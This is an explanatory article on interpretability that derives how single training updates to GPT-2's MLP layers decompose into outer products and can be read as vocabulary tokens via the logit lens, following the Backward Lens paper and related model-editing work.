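# Reading Language Model Gradients as Vocabulary Tokens

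## How language models are trained, and how their insides are read as words

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", GPT-2 medium, a model with about 330 million weights, continues with "Barcelona". To train it to continue with "Paris" instead, someone can run the prompt through the model, measure how far the output is from "Paris", work out which small change to each weight would narrow the gap, and then adjust all the weights slightly in that direction. These steps make up one training update. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns grammar and facts, consists of a great many such updates on ordinary text.

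Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, made this change to GPT-2 medium and translated parts of the change into words. In one of the middle layers, the change to the weights decoded mostly to "Paris". The translation relies on how this kind of network builds up a prediction, and on a 2020 discovery about the vectors it produces along the way.

### From a prompt to a prediction

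GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on machine translation. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits the Messi prompt into six: "L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for". An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is 1,024 numbers long in GPT-2 medium, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

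From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. Each contains an attention part and an MLP part, and each part takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

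Here $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention moves information between positions. At "for", it can use the vectors at "Messi" and the other earlier tokens, but not those at later ones. The MLP processes each position separately.

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them:

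$$\text{MLP}(x) = f(x\,FF_1)\,FF_2$$

The first matrix, $FF_1$, expands the input from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. The function $f$ pushes negative values to roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The second matrix, $FF_2$, reduces the result back to 1,024 numbers. Each of the 4,096 hidden units is a neuron, with its input weights in a column of $FF_1$ and its output weights in a row of $FF_2$. A neuron's input weights and output weights are therefore each a vector of the same length as the residual stream, which the decoding methods below require.

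After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $D$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Out come 50,257 scores, the logits. A token gets a high logit when the final vector points in much the same direction as that token's column. The softmax function turns the logits $\hat y$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

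$$\hat p[k] = \frac{e^{\hat y[k]}}{\sum_j e^{\hat y[j]}}$$

The probabilities at the last position, "for", are the model's prediction of the next token.

### The second pass

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong a prediction was, which for language models is normally the cross-entropy loss. For one target token $t$, the loss is $L = -\log \hat p[t]$. If the target is "Paris", the loss is about 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1% and about 0.1 when the probability is 90%.

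For every weight matrix $W$ there is a gradient matrix of the same size, whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each weight grows. Training subtracts a multiple of it:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. (Katz and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and a negative learning rate, which is worth knowing before comparing formulas.)

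Backpropagation computes all these gradients in a single backward pass. During the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the software keeps each layer's inputs in memory. The backward pass then starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse order. It first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's logit, which is $\hat p[k]$ for every token $k$ except the target $t$, and $\hat p[t] - 1$ for the target. This derivative is positive for "Barcelona" and negative for "Paris", so the loss would increase if the "Barcelona" logit were raised and decrease if the "Paris" logit were.

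The backward pass uses the chain rule to carry this list of derivatives back towards the input. It multiplies by the transpose of each matrix used in the forward pass and by the slope of each nonlinear function. The result at each layer and token position is an error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. Papers usually call it the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, and Katz and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the hidden state of the backward pass. Because attention brought information from "Messi" to "for" in the forward pass, it also carries error from "for" back to "Messi", so a loss at one position produces error vectors at earlier ones too. A layer's gradient matrix is made up only of the layer's inputs and error vectors, as the next section proves.

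### The logit lens

Between the embedding and the final layer, the residual stream is a column of numbers with no labels. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the simplest way of decoding it, which is to take the vector from a middle layer and treat it as if it were the last one. For an internal vector $x$,

$$\text{LL}(x) = \text{Softmax}(\text{ln}_f(x)\,D)$$

where $\text{ln}_f$ is the model's final normalisation. This is the logit lens. It requires no training and yields a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

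The test ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers tended to decode to nonsense, or to words that were only the right part of speech. The rankings became sensible around the middle layers, and later layers refined them. After "model with 175", intermediate layers ranked "million" first before the model settled on a comma (the real text has "billion"). After "an aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" until later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". In a passage that repeats the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

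The mathematics does not guarantee readable results. *interpreting GPT* points out that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, and the final matrix would then produce nonsense from its middle layers. The post offers two reasons why real models are more readable. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so the network can easily keep one coordinate system throughout. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Both reasons are plausible, though the post calls it puzzling that the input token vanishes so abruptly from the readings after the first layer.

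The post also cautions that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations. The lens works poorly on some models, and Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) report trouble with GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Researchers have still kept using the lens and methods derived from it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that such readings can expose facts a model has been told not to reveal.

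Because the stream is a running sum, one can decode each term as well as the total. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes a token's final logit as a sum of contributions from each attention output, each MLP output and the starting embedding, so one can examine what each part of the network adds.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Multiplying out the MLP formula neuron by neuron gives

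$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s column in $FF_1$ and $v_i$ its row in $FF_2$. The input is compared with each key $k_i$; the better the match, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to the stream. Vaswani and colleagues had already noticed that this resembles a lookup in a memory, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). So far this is only algebra, and it would hold for random weights. Whether the keys and values of a trained model correspond to anything a person would recognise is an empirical matter.

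In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied which text activates individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons and retrieved the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most. Graduate students then searched these openings for patterns and found at least one for every sampled neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

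For the values, the researchers multiplied each $v_i$ by the output embedding matrix and checked whether the top-ranked token was the word that came next in the key's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In one of the best cases, the value's top-ranked token was "part", which was the true next word in 92% of its key's top 50 examples, such as "owing in large part". This is good evidence that some neurons in the upper layers detect a context and promote its likely continuation. We can conclude little from it about the lower layers, where the researchers suspected that vectors may not share the output's coordinate system.

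Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used a looser test in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Annotators examined the 30 top-ranked tokens for each value vector and looked for a theme that at least four of them shared. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, one value vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". Overall, 37% of the top tokens fitted some concept, against 16% for random vectors with matching mean and spread. The gap matters more than the 37% alone, because people find themes in lists of words rather easily. As a causal check, the researchers increased the weight of just ten value vectors, which cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half.

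When Geva and colleagues decoded the complete output of an MLP layer, the sum of all its weighted values, much of the meaning disappeared. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a concept, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. A sum can be unreadable even when its parts are readable, so it matters how one splits a vector or matrix before decoding it. Researchers still use the neuron-by-neuron view. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split activations into recognisable features.

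### From activations to gradients

All of these methods decode either activations, which the model computes as it runs, or weights, which stay fixed during the run. This is typical of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn a network's inner computations into algorithms people can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the objects of study as components of the forward pass. Researchers had used gradients for years, but largely to estimate importance, such as how much each part of an input mattered to the output.

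In February 2024 Shahar Katz, Yonatan Belinkov, Mor Geva and Lior Wolf, at the Technion and Tel Aviv University, asked whether a gradient has content of its own that one can read as tokens. As far as they could tell, nobody had projected a language model's gradients into the vocabulary before. The idea follows naturally from the work above, to which Geva had contributed. The error vector at an MLP layer's output has the same length as the residual stream, so the logit lens can take it as input, but only an experiment could show whether sensible words come out. Their paper won a best paper award in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

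Gradients were impractically large to decode vector by vector. The gradient of a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neuron-sized vectors, and the model has 48 such matrices, so one update would require decoding nearly 200,000 vectors. The Backward Lens reads gradients by first decomposing them, which leaves only six vectors per matrix, one for each token of the Messi prompt. In layer 14, the vector that the final token "for" contributes to the gradient of the first matrix decodes to "Team". The vector it contributes to the gradient of the second matrix has "Paris" at the very bottom of its ranking. Training subtracts the gradient, so the tokens that the update promotes appear at the bottom.

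### Editing a fact

Changing Messi's "Barcelona" to "Paris" is an example of model editing, which means altering a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME, an editor that changes the second matrix of a single MLP layer. In the paper's running example, ROME changes the model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

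It is easy to get a model to repeat a new answer to one prompt, but a good edit should also hold when the question is reworded and leave other facts unchanged. To test this, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement that the model initially rates as unlikely. It also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about similar subjects, for which the answer should not change. For the Space Needle, these subjects could be other sights in Seattle.

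Plain gradient training does badly on that last part. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a false statement, the new answer became more probable than the old one on every edited prompt and on 96.6% of paraphrases. But the correct answer remained more probable on only 10.3% of the neighbourhood prompts. In another of their examples, two editing methods meant to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine also caused the model to describe Robert Millikan, a physicist who was not part of the edit, as a medical scientist. CounterFact is still used, for example in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), and it supplied the prompts for most of the Backward Lens experiments.

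Editing a model raises separate questions about what an update writes and how the model later retrieves a stored fact. The gradient shows directly which vectors training adds to which weights. Finding which layers and token positions carry the answer from "Messi" to the final prediction requires studying the forward pass. Meng and colleagues studied storage by changing the weights. To study recall, they scrambled the subject's embedding and restored internal activations one at a time to see which of them brought the right answer back. Finding "Paris" in an update to layer 14 shows what training adds there, but it does not establish that the model was getting "Barcelona" from that layer before the update, or that the addition will affect the model's answer to a differently worded question about Messi.

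## What the algebra of a single update proves

The gradient matrix for one half of an MLP layer in GPT-2 medium has about 4.2 million entries. When the model trains on one short prompt, a few pairs of vectors determine all of them. The chain rule is enough to show why, and it also explains how "Paris" gets into an update towards "Paris" and why it appears at the bottom of the ranking.

### A gradient matrix is a sum of outer products

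Take any weight matrix $W$ that multiplies a row vector. At token position $i$ it receives an input $x_i$ and produces $z_i = x_i W$. If one weight $W[a,b]$ grows slightly, only the number $z_i[b]$ changes at that position, and it changes at the rate $x_i[a]$. The loss responds to $z_i[b]$ at the rate $\delta_i[b]$, which is one entry of the error vector. The chain rule multiplies the two rates. Because the model uses the same matrix at all $n$ positions, the effects add up:

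$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W[a,b]} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i[a]\,\delta_i[b], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

Each term $x_i^{\top}\delta_i$ is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. Its rows are all multiples of $\delta_i$ and its columns are all multiples of $x_i^{\top}$. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, so an outer product has rank 1, or rank 0 if either vector is zero. A sum of $n$ such matrices has rank at most $n$.

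The Messi prompt has six tokens, so the gradient of each MLP matrix has rank at most 6, although a matrix of that shape could have rank 1,024. The gradient can therefore be written as six pairs of vectors, each pair containing one vector of 1,024 numbers and one of 4,096, which takes 30,720 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) gives a slightly tighter bound on the rank: the number of independent inputs or the number of independent error vectors, whichever is smaller. Repeating a word in a prompt does not normally lower the rank, because the model adds a different position vector to each occurrence, which makes the inputs differ. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, the rank nearly always equals the number of tokens.

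Katz and colleagues (2024) credit earlier work with noticing the low rank for a single input, and present their own lemma as the first to explain and predict it for a sequence. That slightly overstates the lemma's novelty, because Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, had already written the gradient as a sum of rank-1 terms over the examples in a batch, and added that a transformer needs only a further sum over token positions. They used the decomposition to build MEND, an editor whose small auxiliary networks alter the two vectors in each term, which takes far less computation than processing the whole matrix. *DAGER* (2024) uses the same theorem to reconstruct a text from the gradients it produced.

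The decomposition is most convenient for a single edited prompt. If the loss covers a batch of prompts, $n$ counts the tokens in all of them. Once a batch contains more than 1,024 tokens, the lemma's bound no longer restricts the rank of a matrix in GPT-2 medium. The sum is still exact, but it has more pairs of vectors than the matrix has independent directions, so using it saves no work.

### Why the last layer has rank 1

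In the Messi example the loss scores only the prediction at "for". The MLP in the last layer writes its output into the residual stream at every position, but no attention layer comes after it. Its output at "Messi" therefore has no route to the prediction at "for", and changing that output would leave the loss exactly as it was. The error vectors at the first five positions are zero. Only one term of the sum survives:

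$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x_n^{\top}\delta_n$$

One layer down, the last attention layer can still carry information from "Messi" to "for", so the error vectors at earlier positions are generally nonzero.

The zeros come from the choice of loss, so they aren't evidence about what information the last layer stores. Ordinary pretraining scores the prediction at every position, which gives each position in the last layer its own error vector. The last layer's gradient can therefore have rank $n$, like any other layer's.

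### Which vectors to decode

The logit lens works only on vectors of the same length as the residual stream, which is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. For the first MLP matrix, $FF_1$, the inputs $x_i$ have 1,024 entries and the error vectors have 4,096, one per neuron. For the second, $FF_2$, the inputs are the 4,096 activations and the error vectors have 1,024 entries. So one decodes the inputs for $FF_1$ and the error vectors for $FF_2$.

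Nothing gets lost by treating the remaining half of each pair as a list of coefficients. For neuron $j$'s input weights in $FF_1$ and its output weights in $FF_2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial FF_1}[j] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i[j]\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial FF_2}[j] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i[j]\,\delta_i$$

$x_i$ and $\delta_i$ stand for different vectors in the two formulas, since each matrix has its own inputs and error vectors. All 4,096 neuron gradients are mixtures of the same six vectors, so reading those six covers them all. Llama 2 has two matrices in place of GPT-2's $FF_1$ because its MLP multiplies two expanded versions of the input together. Both matrices receive the same $x_i$, as Katz and colleagues note, so the readings for $FF_1$ apply to both.

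The inputs to $FF_1$ come from the forward pass, so they are the same whether the target is "Paris" or "Tokyo". When the gradient of $FF_1$ in layer 14 decodes to "Team" at the position of "for", that describes how the model processed the prompt. In this gradient, the target affects only the coefficients $\delta_i[j]$, which determine how much of the "Team" vector each neuron gains or loses, and the logit lens cannot decode those. The error vectors of $FF_2$, by contrast, do depend on the target, so they are the place to look for "Paris".

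### The first error vector

The backward pass begins at the unembedding matrix $D$. Write $d_k$ for token $k$'s column of $D$, which for brevity can be called the token's embedding. If $h$ is the final vector at the last position, the logit of token $k$ is the dot product $h\cdot d_k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is $\hat p[k]$, or $\hat p[t]-1$ for the target $t$. Ignoring normalisation for now, the chain rule gives the error vector at $h$, which we can call $g$:

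$$g = (\hat p[t]-1)\,d_t + \sum_{k\neq t}\hat p[k]\,d_k$$

This is a sum of token embeddings. The target has a negative weight and every other token a positive one. Collecting terms gives a shorter version:

$$g = \sum_k \hat p[k]\,d_k - d_t$$

The first term is the average embedding, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. So $g$ points from the target's embedding to this average. If the model gave the target a probability of 1, the two would be equal and $g$ would be zero.

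This is the only place where the mathematics alone puts vocabulary into a gradient. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) studies how much information the same product loses when it maps 50,257 derivatives to a much shorter vector.

A model with three tokens and two dimensions makes the formula concrete. Suppose the target is "Paris":

| Token | Embedding | Probability | Weight in $g$ | Dot product with $g$ |
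|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Paris | (0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| the | (−1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

Adding up the weighted embeddings gives

$$g = 0.7\,(1,0) - 0.9\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(-1,0) = (0.5,\,-0.9)$$

The last column contains the scores the logit lens would rank, without its normalisation and softmax. "Barcelona" comes first, "the" second and "Paris" last.

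### Reading the ranking from the bottom

Because training subtracts the gradient, an update to $FF_2$ promotes the tokens that its error vector ranks lowest. In the example, the update pushes along $-g = (-0.5, 0.9)$, where "Paris" scores 0.9 and "Barcelona" scores −0.5.

One could just as well flip the vector's sign before decoding it and read from the top. With RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama 2, this exactly reverses the ranking. In GPT-2 the reversal is only approximate, because the normalisation also adds a learned constant vector, which does not change sign with the input.

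The reversal does not apply to $FF_1$, because its decoded vectors are inputs. The update adds a copy of the input to each neuron or subtracts one from it, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. One reads these vectors from the top of the ranking, as with any other hidden state.

In the example, "the" has a weight of +0.2, which means the loss would fall if its logit fell. But its score is −0.5, so the update raises the logit. This happens because the embedding of "the" points directly away from that of "Barcelona", so moving the hidden vector away from "Barcelona" moves it towards "the". Three logits cannot all move independently when the hidden vector has two dimensions, and neither can 50,257 when it has 1,024. A token near the bottom of a real ranking may be there because raising its logit would reduce the loss, or because its embedding points away from that of a token whose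 logit the update lowers, and the ranking does not distinguish these cases.

### Does the target dominate?

Katz and colleagues state that the target's embedding dominates the first error vector. This is provably true in the sense that the target always has the largest weight in absolute value. Its weight has absolute value $1-\hat p[t]$, and the other tokens' weights are their probabilities, which add up to $1-\hat p[t]$, so none of them can be larger.

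But the same fact limits how far the target can stand out. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the weights sum to zero, while analysing how training moves the embeddings themselves. The target's weight therefore balances all the others combined. It is always half of the total absolute weight, whatever the model predicts, so how far the target stands out depends on how the other half is spread across the remaining tokens.

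If the model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, no other token's weight comes close in size to the target's. But if the target is "Paris" and the model gives it 1% and "Barcelona" 95%, the weights are −0.99 for "Paris" and 0.95 for "Barcelona", so neither clearly dominates. The vector is then approximately the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. This often helps interpretation, because the old answer should appear at one end of the ranking and the new one at the other.

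When the model already gives the target a high probability, the whole error vector is small because there is little to correct. At a probability of 99%, the target's weight is −0.01 and the other weights add up to 0.01. The false answers in CounterFact start out unlikely, so their target weights are close to −1, which is about as favourable to the method as possible. In ordinary text, many next words are easy to predict, so a large share of error vectors must be much smaller.

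To get rankings from the weights, we also need to know how the embeddings relate to each other. Katz and colleagues assume that the embeddings are homogeneous and that the coefficients are independent of them, so they expect the target to rank last. This would be provable if all embeddings had equal length and were at right angles, because each token's score would then be its weight times the same constant. Real embeddings cannot all be at right angles, since a space of 1,024 dimensions allows at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular vectors and the vocabulary has more tokens than that.

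Two departures from the ideal could matter in practice. The first is embedding length. A token whose embedding points the same way as the target's but is twice as long would get a score twice as negative, and so displace the target from the bottom of the ranking. The second, more interesting one is similarity between the old answer and the new one. This can make the target stand out less, although Katz and colleagues expect related tokens to make it stand out more. Suppose the model gives "Barcelona" 70% and "Madrid" 10%, and the target is "Madrid". Whatever their embeddings share, perhaps something like "Spanish city", gets weight $0.7-0.9=-0.2$, while what distinguishes them enters at nearly full strength. An edit between similar tokens should therefore decode largely to the difference between them, which may be harder to recognise than a city's name.

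A different distortion is harmless. The embeddings of trained models tend to cluster away from the origin, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk describe, which is equivalent to adding the same vector to every embedding. This shared vector cancels out of $g$ because the weights sum to zero. It also adds the same amount to every token's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

### What reaches the layers below

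So far the result concerns the very top of the model. The residual stream extends it downwards, at least in part. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and the derivative of a sum with respect to one of its terms is 1. Two things follow. The error vector at an MLP's output equals the error vector of the stream just after that layer. And going one layer down leaves the error vector intact and adds whatever returns through the layer's own attention and MLP:

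$$\delta^{(l-1)} = \delta^{(l)} + (\text{error returning through layer } l)$$

At the last position, then, every layer's error vector includes a complete copy of $g$ plus a growing number of other terms. This is why Katz and colleagues say that $g$ takes part in the gradients of all the MLPs. The algebra does not determine how large the other terms are. They might reinforce the copy, outweigh it or cancel it, and we can find out which only by measuring a trained model.

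At earlier positions the guarantee is even weaker. The stream at "Messi" affects the stream at "for" only through attention, which multiplies vectors by its own learned matrices, so no unchanged copy of $g$ reaches "Messi". If "Paris" appears in an error vector there, that is an empirical finding about the trained matrices, and there is no reason to expect it in a network with random weights.

### Imprint and shift

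Suppose we update one MLP layer and then run it again on the same input. Katz and colleagues call what happens in $FF_1$ the "imprint" and what happens in $FF_2$ the "shift". Their proof takes one token position at a time.

Start with $FF_2$. Let $a$ be the vector of activations and $\delta$ the error vector at the layer's output. Neuron $j$'s output weights $v_j$ become $v_j - \eta\,a[j]\,\delta$. Since the layer's output is the sum of $a[j]\,v_j$, it changes by

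$$\Delta m = -\eta\sum_j a[j]^2\,\delta = -\eta\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\delta$$

The update moves the output in the direction opposite to the error vector. Each neuron's contribution is scaled by its squared activation, which is never negative, so all neurons move the output in the same direction. For example, if a neuron has a slightly negative activation, the update subtracts "Paris" from its output weights. Multiplying that change by the negative activation adds "Paris" to the output.

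Let the three-token model have two neurons with activations 2 and 0.5, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The squared norm is $4+0.25=4.25$, and

$$\Delta m = -0.1\times4.25\times(0.5,\,-0.9) = (-0.2125,\;0.3825)$$

The strongly active neuron accounts for 94% of this. Its activation is four times as large as the other neuron's, but its contribution is sixteen times as large, because the activation scales both the change in its weights and the effect of those weights on the layer's output.

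If this is the last layer, with no normalisation after it, we can calculate how the update changes the prediction. A final vector of about (0.626, −1.320) yields the original probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding $\Delta m$ lowers "Barcelona" from 70% to 59.0% and raises the target, "Paris", from 10% to 15.3%, so the loss on "Paris" falls from 2.30 to 1.88. But "the" also rises, from 20% to 25.8%, a slightly larger gain in percentage points than that of "Paris".

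Now $FF_1$. Here $x$ is the layer's input, and $\delta[j]$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron $j$'s pre-activation, the number that enters the nonlinear function. Training changes the neuron's input weights $k_j$ by $-\eta\,\delta[j]\,x$. On the same input, the pre-activation $x\cdot k_j$ therefore changes by

$$-\eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2\,\delta[j]$$

To see which neurons gain a copy of $x$ and which lose one, follow the error back through the layer. If $\delta_{out}$ is the error vector at the MLP's output and $f'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function at neuron $j$, then

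$$\delta[j] = f'\,(\delta_{out}\cdot v_j)$$

In the example, a neuron with output weights (0, 1) writes towards "Paris". With a slope of 1, its error is −0.9. If the squared norm of the input is 5, its pre-activation rises by $0.1\times5\times0.9=0.45$. A neuron with output weights (1, 0) writes towards "Barcelona", and its pre-activation falls by 0.25. The target therefore influences $FF_1$ by determining which neurons are strengthened, even though each neuron's update is a scaled copy of the input. If the slope is zero, as it is for an inactive neuron in a network that sets negative values to zero, nothing changes.

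A small update always moves a neuron's activation in the direction that lowers the loss, even where the slope of the nonlinear function $f$ is negative. The slope enters once in $\delta[j]$ and again when the changed pre-activation passes through $f$, so it appears squared. Katz and colleagues' caution about GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2, which decreases slightly for inputs below about −0.75, is therefore unnecessary for small steps.

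The proof updates the two matrices separately, while training changes them together. To first order in the learning rate the effects simply add. The contribution from $FF_1$ is

$$-\eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2\sum_j (f')^2\,(\delta_{out}\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

and its dot product with $\delta_{out}$ can never be positive. Thus the imprint, too, moves the layer's output against the error vector or leaves it alone, though usually at an angle, because it can only use the output weights that the neurons already have. Katz and colleagues speak of two phases. These are two parts of one simultaneous change.

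Very little in this derivation is specific to language models. It would also hold for an image classifier with random weights, provided it had two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Imprint and shift therefore reliably describe what gradient descent does to an MLP, but they are poor evidence about how a particular model stores facts. The further claim that the output shifts "towards the target" also requires the error vector in that layer to look like a negative copy of the target's embedding. The algebra proves this only near the top of the model, subject to the points above about dominance.

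### Other positions and other prompts

With six tokens there are six pairs of vectors in the update, and a rerun at one position meets all of them. For any linear layer with input $x_i$, the full change in output is

$$\Delta z_i = -\eta\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k\cdot x_i)\,\delta_k$$

The term with $k=i$ is the one in the proof. The other five terms are error vectors from other positions, weighted by how similar their inputs are to $x_i$. They can strengthen or weaken the shift at "for". If one position has by far the largest error vector, the shorter proof is a good approximation at that position.

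Subtracting a small enough multiple of the gradient always lowers the loss on the prompt as a whole, unless the gradient is zero. This guarantee does not cover how the reduction is divided among positions.

The formula also holds when $x_i$ comes from a prompt that was not used in the update. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* applies it to an entire training run, writing a layer's trained weights as their starting values plus one outer product for every training input. An input orthogonal to all the training inputs therefore gets the same output as it would from the starting weights. The paper traces the underlying mathematics to the 1960s.

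This means that a single edit also affects other prompts to the extent that they produce similar activations in that layer. The effect is useful for a rephrased question about Messi but unwelcome for a question about another footballer. Plain gradient descent has no term that separates the two cases, which fits the damage to neighbouring facts that Meng and colleagues found.

### What a real training step adds

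The decomposition into outer products and the bound on the rank hold exactly in real transformers. Normalisation, biases and dropout change the values of $x_i$ and $\delta_i$, but the gradient is still a sum of their outer products. The formula for the first error vector and the proof of imprint and shift are less robust because they rely on simplifications that Katz and colleagues acknowledge.

**Normalisation** is the most serious of these. On its way down, $g$ has to pass back through the model's final normalisation. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the exact derivative for RMSNorm, which divides a vector $x$ of length $d$ by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With all gains set to 1, the error vector becomes

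$$g' = \frac{1}{r}\left(g - (g\cdot\hat x)\,\hat x\right), \qquad \hat x = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The factor $1/r$ makes error vectors small wherever the stream is large. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the same inverse relation for LayerNorm, the type of normalisation GPT-2 uses. The part in brackets removes the component of $g$ that lies along the stream, as *Transforming Rank* (2026) explains. Normalisation discards the stream's length, so lengthening the stream cannot reduce the loss. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes one more direction from $g$.

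Suppose that in the three-token example RMSNorm, with equal gains, produced the final vector (0.626, −1.320). This vector is almost parallel to $g$, which is (0.5, −0.9), so the projection leaves only about (0.059, 0.028) of $g$, up to the scaling factor. An update against this remainder lowers the logits of both "Barcelona" and "Paris" and raises only that of "the". The loss on "Paris" still falls because the logit of "Barcelona" falls further, but a reader could not guess the target from the promoted tokens. Removing one direction from 1,024 normally does far less harm than removing one from two, though it could matter whenever the error lines up with the stream.

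Newer architectures such as OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 place an additional RMSNorm between each MLP's output and the residual stream, according to *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026). The backward pass through this RMSNorm rescales and projects the error vector, so the error vector in the gradient of $FF_2$ no longer equals that of the residual stream.

Biases are constants that a layer adds to its output. The bias of $FF_2$ has the gradient $\sum_i\delta_i$. With one position, updating this bias moves the output by a further $-\eta\,\delta$, or (−0.05, 0.09) in the example. This change points the same way as the shift, but it applies in full to every prompt, including prompts unrelated to Messi.

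Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The formulas apply to the units that remain, but a rerun draws a new random selection, so the layer does not receive the same input. Turning dropout off, as one would for a controlled edit, avoids this problem.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, changes the update after the gradient has been computed. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this estimate equals the size of the current gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the full learning rate. In the example, both neurons' output weights would change by (−0.1, 0.1), regardless of their activations, and the output would move by (−0.25, 0.25). The update then favours "the" and "Paris" equally. Adam leaves the error vectors unchanged, as Katz and colleagues note, but the matrix that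 training applies is no longer the sum of outer products, and its rank can exceed $n$.

This rescaling has measurable effects in the unembedding matrix. The gradient for token $k$'s embedding is its weight in $g$ times the final hidden vector, so the embedding of a token that the model considers very unlikely should hardly move. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, show that Adam turns these tiny but consistent gradients into steps of nearly full size. They trained existing models on new material, such as Korean text, and measured how much worse the models became on the old material. Raising the small constant in Adam's denominator for the unembedding matrix alone prevented 39.4% to 67.9% of that deterioration in seven stable settings. The tokens responsible have such small gradients that someone reading only the raw gradient would have dismissed them.

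**Changes to other layers** undermine the premise of the rerun. A normal training step updates all 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, attention included, so on the next run layer 14 receives a somewhat different input. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reproduces a formula by Ren and Sutherland that covers the entire network. For a prompt $u$ after one training step on a prompt $q$, the log-probabilities change by

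$$\Delta\log\hat p(u) \approx -\eta\,A(u)\,K(u,q)\,G(q)$$

$G$ is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target's entry. For each pair of tokens, $K$ measures how much their logits on the two prompts depend on the same weights. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Because $K$ is a sum over all the model's weights, the layers' contributions add up for small steps, and interactions between layers enter only at second order in the learning rate.

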